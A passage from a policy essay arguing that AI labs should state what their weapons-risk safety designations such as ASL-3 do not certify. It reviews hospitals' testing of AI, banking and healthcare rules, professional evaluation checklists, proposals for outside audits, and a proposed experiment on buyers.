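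The averages also don't show that some hospitals test very little. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey to look at whether hospitals checked their predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias and monitored them after launch. About a third of hospitals that used predictive models did none of the three for most of their models. Of those hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI, the kind that writes letters.

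Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a careful trial to a quick, informal check. The figures probably overstate how many hospitals test generative AI, because a doctor has to read a generated letter to check it, while a computer can compare a predicted readmission with what happened.

Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year before, but they give no figures for local testing. After adjusting for other differences, they found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. These hospitals had also been less likely to test their predictive models, so generative AI seems to be reaching some of the hospitals least prepared to check it.

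None of this shows that a safety designation caused a hospital to skip a test, because the surveys didn't cover why hospitals hadn't tested. Comparable figures for banks and law firms are hard to find, though Harvey and the largest American banks have run their own tests.

### What the law requires

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, a well-known 2011 Federal Reserve letter that guided banks on checking models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats validating vendors' products as an important part of managing models, whether the bank or an outside party does the work. It also calls it sound practice to keep checking that a vendor's model is accurate and still suits its purpose. The same principles apply even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

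In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from this guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover the models that have an ASL, though it would otherwise be a good answer to a bank that wanted to rely on ASL-3. A large bank that scores loan applications with a conventional statistical model has detailed advice on validation, but if it gives the same applications to Claude, it has only a reminder that its own risk management should determine the controls.

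The guidance is also weaker than it sounds for the models it does cover. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, which might lead to firmer requirements.

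American healthcare has a binding rule, but it concerns discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to health programmes that receive federal money. One of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also gives them an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity, but 92.210 was not among them. The other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

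A model that drafts letters from a full record will usually see the patient's age and sex, so it could well come under this duty if drafting a letter counts as supporting a clinical decision. Automated medical coding tools don't count, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, so the duty probably doesn't cover many of the billing-code suggestions that 45% of hospitals got from AI in 2025.

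The government hasn't specified how often a hospital must look for bias. Counting errors separately for patients who need an interpreter would be good evidence of a reasonable effort, but the regulation doesn't require it. The regulation also doesn't set a standard of accuracy, so a tool that left medicines out of everybody's letters equally often might not break it.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a deployer to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights,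 it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

The article doesn't explicitly require a deployer to measure accuracy before using the system. The Act leaves most of that work to the supplier of the high-risk system, who can test it in general but not on every hospital's records. A hospital would struggle to monitor a system properly without counting its errors, so the monitoring duty may lead to testing in practice, but perhaps only after patients have received the letters.

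These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A tool that only drafts letters may not be high-risk at all.

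The amendment also removed an obstacle to testing for fairness. A hospital can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing patients' ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such data. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deployers may use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. But the same article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

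### What professional checklists ask for

A deployer's profession might require a test even if the law doesn't. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Law Society of Ireland have published guides for members choosing AI tools. Neither guide mentions frontier labs' designations, so neither accepts them as evidence. The guides differ greatly in how much they have members ask about results.

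The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) teaches doctors to ask which performance measures a vendor reports, whether anyone has tested the tool in real practice and how results vary between settings. For generative tools, it says they should also ask whether anyone has assessed accuracy and when the tool is more likely to make things up. It advises caution if a vendor claims "no notable biases" without separate results for different patient groups, or calls a tool "validated" without explaining how. ASL-3 does not cover any of these questions.

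The AMA comes closest to accepting a general credential in its advice on medical devices. It tells doctors that a device with FDA clearance is "likely safe but careful due diligence is required". It also explains that clearance doesn't always involve clinical testing, which helps doctors judge how much to rely on it.

The AMA doesn't tell a practice to run its own test. Its questions are mostly for the vendor, who can answer them all honestly with results from hospitals that keep better records. The AMA does tell doctors to ask whether the data match their own patients, so a careful reader would notice the difference, but would still not know the error rate in their own practice.

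The Law Society of Ireland's *Evaluating AI Vendors* has a scoring sheet with 34 criteria worth up to five points each, for a total of 170. Most concern confidentiality, contracts, where the vendor keeps data, whether it trains models on clients' documents, and how to leave the vendor. None covers how often the tool gets the law right. The closest ones cover whether a solicitor can verify the output and who is liable for inaccurate answers.

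A vendor could therefore score all 170 points without producing a single accuracy figure. It could also get the lowest mark on every criterion under professional obligations, including the one about verification, and still score 154, or 91%. The sheet's "Proceed" rating starts at 80%. The accompanying text does tell firms to understand a system's limitations before signing, so a careful firm wouldn't rely on the total alone.

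One can reasonably argue for this approach, because client confidentiality is a serious duty and a firm that checked where its documents go would not mistake ASL-3 for protection of client secrets. Solicitors also have to check each piece of work anyway, so they may not need an average error rate. Those checks work well for an invented case, which a solicitor will discover on looking it up, but badly for a relevant precedent that the tool failed to find, because there is nothing on the page to check. To learn how often the tool misses such precedents, the firm would have to run it on old matters where the relevant cases are already known.

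Hospitals can also apply for a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI, launched in June 2026 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that its standards include reducing bias and monitoring and validating safety performance. These standards are much closer to what patients need than a weapons threshold is. But the certification applies to the organisation, so a patient or smaller hospital that took it as proof that a particular model writes accurate letters would be making the same mistake as deployers who take misuse safeguards as proof of accuracy.

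### What a small clinic can't afford

At five minutes a letter, checking 600 letters takes 50 hours, or 100 if two doctors grade each one. A large hospital can manage this, even a few times a year, but a clinic with three doctors probably can't.

Besides the cost, a small deployer may have too few recent records to check each group. Suppose a small hospital discharges 20 patients a week, two of whom need an interpreter. It would need nearly three years of records to find 300 letters for that group, and some would be too old to resemble current practice. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, it would need almost 30 years of records.

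The American anti-discrimination rule covers organisations of every size, but what counts as a reasonable effort to reduce the risk depends partly on size and resources, according to Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act*. That is fair to the clinic, though its patients face the same risk from a missing blood thinner as anyone else's. Poorer hospitals may also have the most need to test their models, despite having the least money to do so. Nong says in the university's account of the 2025 study that these hospitals tend to buy models "off the shelf", and that such models may not suit local patients.

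A small test is still worth doing because it can catch a terrible model, though it can't tell a good one from a mediocre one. Checking thirty letters takes two and a half hours. If the model makes a serious error in 20% of letters, the clinic is almost certain to see at least one. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 79%, and at 1% it is only 26%.

Ten clinics that use the same product in the same way could each check 30 letters and pool the results. If they found no errors in the 300 letters, they could put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. The pooled figure could hide bad results at one clinic, just as an overall figure can hide bad results for one group of patients, but it would be far better than ten separate estimates from 30 letters each.

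Otherwise the clinic can have a doctor check every letter against the record before it goes out, and keep a log of the mistakes. After a year or so, the log would be a decent test, as long as the doctor stayed alert after weeks of correct letters. But at five minutes a letter, checking might use up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

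## Should labs state what their designations do not certify?

Labs should probably add a sentence or two beside every designation on what it covers and what it doesn't. For ASL-3, the lab would explain that the tests behind the label concerned weapons and didn't measure how often the model leaves a medicine out of a discharge letter. These statements would take little effort to write and would correct some mistaken beliefs, though they might not persuade many hospitals to run a test they had planned to skip.

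Nobody seems to have published an argument that labs should state what their designations do not certify. The closest proposals concern audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit report on a frontier lab should list the risks the auditor left out and explain why, for instance because the lab denied access. They also want labs to publish "verifiable, scoped claims". Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake an auditor's limited findings for a broader endorsement of a system, and wants reports to state their scope and limitations clearly. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from more demand for such reports. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a label that a lab gives its own model, because there is no auditor to add the caveat.

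### The case for a scope statement

Anthropic knows what it tested for CB-1 because it chose the virology tasks and decided which scores were notable. A hospital could work out the scope from the system card, but every other buyer would have to do the same. Anthropic could save them that work by stating once what CB-1 does not certify.

A lab can state what its designation does not certify with almost no effort. Most of the work falls to the hospitals that read the statement and decide to test the model. Suppose that a test takes 50 hours of doctors' time, and that the model turns out to be unsuitable for 40% of the hospitals that run one. Avoiding each bad purchase then takes 50 / 0.4 = 125 hours, which seems worthwhile for a tool that would write letters for years. If the model were unsuitable for only 5% of them, the figure would be 1,000 hours, which is harder to justify. Neither figure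 depends on how many hospitals the statement persuades.

Labs also have a weak incentive to clear up the confusion. A hospital that takes ASL-3 as a sign of accuracy is more likely to buy the model, and Anthropic loses nothing at the time of the sale. There is no evidence that labs encourage this misreading on purpose, and a label about weapons may deter some buyers. But a lab that added a caveat on its own could lose customers to a competitor that didn't, as seems to happen when only one of two drugs carries a warning. Some buyers might switch to a model with no designation, which could be just as inaccurate and easier to misuse. This is a reason for labs to adopt the same wording together, or for a regulator to require it.

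Small deployers have the most to gain from a scope statement. A clinic with three doctors can't check 600 letters in a trial, so the label may be a large part of its evidence. A scope statement won't pay for a trial, but it may stop the clinic from dropping the one check it can do, which is having a doctor read each letter before it goes out.

### Objections

One objection is that no list of exclusions could be complete. ASL-3 doesn't certify that a model protects privacy, writes secure code or is fluent in Welsh, for example. A lab can answer this by stating that the tests covered only the named danger and giving examples of the misreadings buyers are most likely to make. Published guides have already connected ASL-3 with medical diagnosis and with protecting clients' secrets, so a statement for law firms should mention confidentiality. The lab could update the examples as new misreadings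 appear.

A lab could instead try to avoid exclusions by widening the label to cover everything a buyer cares about. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show why this would be hard. They examined part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part had seven components, which they treated as independent and which all had to hold. To be 95% confident in this part, a lab would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 20 components at the same level, overall confidence would fall to about 87%. A certificate of safety, accuracy and fairness in every field would need far more than 20, so it is more honest for a lab to issue a narrow label and state its limits.

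A more serious worry is that people will stop reading the statement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe "paper safety", in which a safety document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They are writing about safety cases, which can be very long, but a single sentence could also become a formality if it appeared word for word on every model. Standard paragraphs in auditors' reports failed to change what readers expected of auditors, while notes about particular drugs did better. So a lab should write the statement for each model. If testers saw the model guess at doses, as they did with Mythos 5.1, the lab should mention that.

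Specific statements go out of date, which adds to the work of providing them. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want each certification to name the model version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially. A scope statement should also name the version, because a vendor may keep using an outdated brochure.

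The statement might benefit a lab more than its customers, because the lab could use it to blame the hospital if a bad letter harmed a patient. But Anthropic and OpenAI already disclaim accuracy in their contracts, so the statement would add little protection. It would mainly help the lab answer a complaint that the label had misled the buyer, which is fair if the buyer saw the statement. It shouldn't protect a lab that knew about a specific fault and left it out of the statement.

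Lawmakers could make the problem worse by granting immunity in return for disclosure. In the related debate about audits, Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Holding auditors liable can also make the wording of results less helpful. One commenter told the US telecommunications agency NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. That would protect auditors, but a bare "yes" is the easiest result to read too much into.

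Labs can fairly reply that checking the letters is the hospital's job. Under the definition Feakins and colleagues use, a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", and Anthropic doesn't know what a particular hospital's records look like. But this is a reason to include the scope statement, because the hospital can do the checking only if it knows that nobody else has done it.

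The last objection, which also seems to have no published advocate, is that a sentence about discharge letters could distract people from the danger the label is meant to signal. Governments and security researchers need to notice when a lab can't rule out that its model could help someone make biological weapons. A lab could reduce the distraction by stating the danger first. Explaining the scope might even make the danger clearer, because a buyer who thinks ASL-3 is a good grade has already missed the warning, but nobody has tested this.

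### Five possible remedies

| Remedy | Who acts | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement beside every use of the label | Labs, then anyone who repeats the label | Keeping the wording current | Buyers ignore it, or vendors cut it |
| New names that don't read as grades | Labs | Revising policies and explaining the change | Buyers read too much into the new name |
| Domain results beside the designation | Labs or outside testers | Expert graders for each field and version | Buyers treat the lab's result as their own |
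| Contract terms for resellers | Labs and cloud companies | Monitoring and enforcement | Labs avoid punishing paying customers |
| Independent evaluation | Government, auditors and labs | Fees, staff and delay | The audit leaves out accuracy and becomes one more label to misread |

The scope statement is the obvious place to start because a lab could add it immediately. The other four options could support it, but none is a good substitute.

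Labs could rename their designations. Singhal comes closest to proposing this, recommending that measures now labelled "safety" be evaluated as security. Anthropic has partly made the change with the name "CB-1", and the July 2026 edition of its scaling policy moves the notes on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to an appendix. But a new name can mislead as badly as the old one, so labs should test it on buyers first.

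Labs should also consider the names that others use. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits. A higher AAL means that readers can be more confident in the auditor's findings, so it is a kind of grade. A buyer might one day see "ASL-3" and "AAL-2" in the same brochure, where ASL-3 would mean that a lab had taken precautions against a danger and AAL-2 that an auditor had been fairly thorough. A busy purchasing manager would probably confuse the two.

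A hospital would learn much more from an error rate on clinical summaries than from a list of things the lab didn't test. Measuring that rate would also cost much more, since doctors would have to grade the summaries and repeat the work for new versions of the model. Labs might choose tests that suit their models, so outside testing would help. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, has started a programme of standardised, independent evaluations on blind datasets. Blind data makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test.

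Even good evaluation results can mislead a buyer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and hard to predict how people will use AI systems. A hospital that works with blurred scans might rely on an error rate measured on typed records. That mistake would be more understandable than relying on ASL-3, because the error rate at least concerns letters, but it could be harder to talk the hospital out of it.

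A lab's contracts could let cloud companies and software vendors cite its designation only if they print the scope statement beside it. This would address brochures that leave out the words about weapons. The lab would need to look for violations and be willing to act against companies that pay it. The contracts also wouldn't cover everyone who writes about the label. Some of the clearest published misreadings of ASL-3 came from a law professor's column and a buyer's guide.

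The most ambitious remedy is independent evaluation, which would take the judgement away from the labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse for audits of AI systems, funded by fees from labs that opt in. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign one to each audit so that labs couldn't choose a lenient one. The federation compares this with crash tests for cars and government approval of drugs, where the public doesn't rely on the maker's assessment.

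Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan. When labs choose and pay their auditors, an auditor may expect more work if its findings are favourable. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence, and that AI auditors may struggle to stay below that because there are so few frontier labs. The clearinghouse would make auditors less dependent on any one lab. But the opt-in fee is a weakness, because a lab that expected a bad result could decline to join.

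For a hospital, the scope of the audits matters more than who runs them. If auditors tested only for catastrophic risks, their findings would be more trustworthy but wouldn't cover the model's accuracy or fairness. Brundage and colleagues would include unintended behaviour, such as unreliable performance that harms users, and they mention false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. An audit with that scope would be useful to a hospital, though it couldn't measure errors on the hospital's own records.

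A badly scoped audit can also achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

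There are several rival plans. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have a non-profit organisation run a fund for assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require labs to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risks would have their own money at stake. An insurer would have reason to care about discharge letters only if its policy covered the harm they cause. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors for the government's classified cyber tests, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It acknowledges that this would take more time and money. The change might make the cyber designation more credible, but a bank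 would learn nothing new about its loan decisions.

Labs have already promised some outside checking. On 29 September 2026, the day after the federation published its clearinghouse proposal, the White House released an accord on "super intelligence". Six AI companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what counts as independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai adds that standards must be affordable for smaller developers.

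States are also creating credentials. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary pilot in Connecticut in which the state chooses the safety outcomes it wants, outside experts check products against them, and participating companies earn a "trusted market signal". The signal will be valuable to buyers if the outcomes include accuracy in the product's field. If they don't, buyers could still take the state-backed signal as proof of accuracy, as they could with ASL-3.

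Campaigners' comparisons could add to the confusion. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms. This explains the idea quickly, but for decades people have misunderstood what financial auditors do. An evaluator's independence also doesn't guarantee trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much work on AI risk.

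### A specimen statement

The following is an illustration. No lab has adopted it.

> We apply ASL-3 protections to this model because we can't rule out that it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The tests behind this label covered only that danger, not how often the model makes mistakes in medical, legal or financial work, or whether its mistakes harm some groups more than others. Unless your supplier shows you separate results for your kind of work, it is safer to assume that nobody has checked.

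For an OpenAI model, the first sentence could begin "We rate this model High in biology and chemistry because" and then give the reason. Either version makes clear that a danger prompted the label, so a higher level shouldn't sound like a better grade.

The second sentence states the general limit before giving examples, so readers should be less likely to treat the examples as a complete list. The third is for managers who would otherwise assume that the software vendor had done the testing. If a lab has relevant results, it should replace the last sentence with them.

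The whole statement is too long for a line in a cloud company's catalogue, but a short form might be "ASL-3: a weapons precaution, not an accuracy test". Barrett and colleagues recommend using visuals rather than text to show executives how confident a lab is in a safety claim. A lab could similarly print a small grid that marks "weapons" as tested and "accuracy in your field" as untested.

### A trial of the statement

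Researchers could test the specimen by adapting the experiment that would show whether hospital buyers over-read ASL-3. They would randomly give each buyer one of four versions of a supplier's file on a model that drafts discharge letters:

- no designation
- the ASL-3 label alone
- the label with the scope statement
- the label with an error rate from a published test on clinical summaries

As before, the buyers would estimate error rates and decide whether to pay for a local test. They would also explain what risk ASL-3 indicates, and their answers would show whether the statement had distracted them from the weapons risk.

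The version with no designation is necessary because a statement can overcorrect. Suppose people who see no designation expect 30 bad letters in 1,000, and people who see only the designation expect 20. If adding the statement returns the estimate to 30, it has removed the designation's influence. If it raises the estimate to 45, it has made people suspicious of the model for no good reason, and some hospitals might reject a useful tool.

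The experiment should check whether readers notice that the published error rate may not apply to this hospital. Every file should mention that the hospital's records are mostly scans, and the fourth version should add that the published test used typed records. A careful reader would still want a local test. If fewer people ordered one after seeing the fourth version than after seeing only the label, publishing domain results would have led readers to read too much into the error rate instead of the label.

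The trial would need more people than an experiment with a single comparison. Suppose that 70% of those who see the label alone would order a local test, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. They would compare three groups with the label-only group, so they should divide the usual 5% significance level by three to avoid false alarms. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group would need roughly:

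n ≈ (2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 390

That makes about 1,560 people in all. Ideally they would come from different hospitals, because colleagues might compare their files.

A cloud company could run a cheaper trial with its customers. It could show the statement on its catalogue page to a random half of the organisations considering a model, then count how many in each half used its testing tools before deploying it. The company would miss any tests that customers ran elsewhere and couldn't see what they believed about the label, but it would be observing real decisions. A lab could ask for such a trial before settling on its wording.
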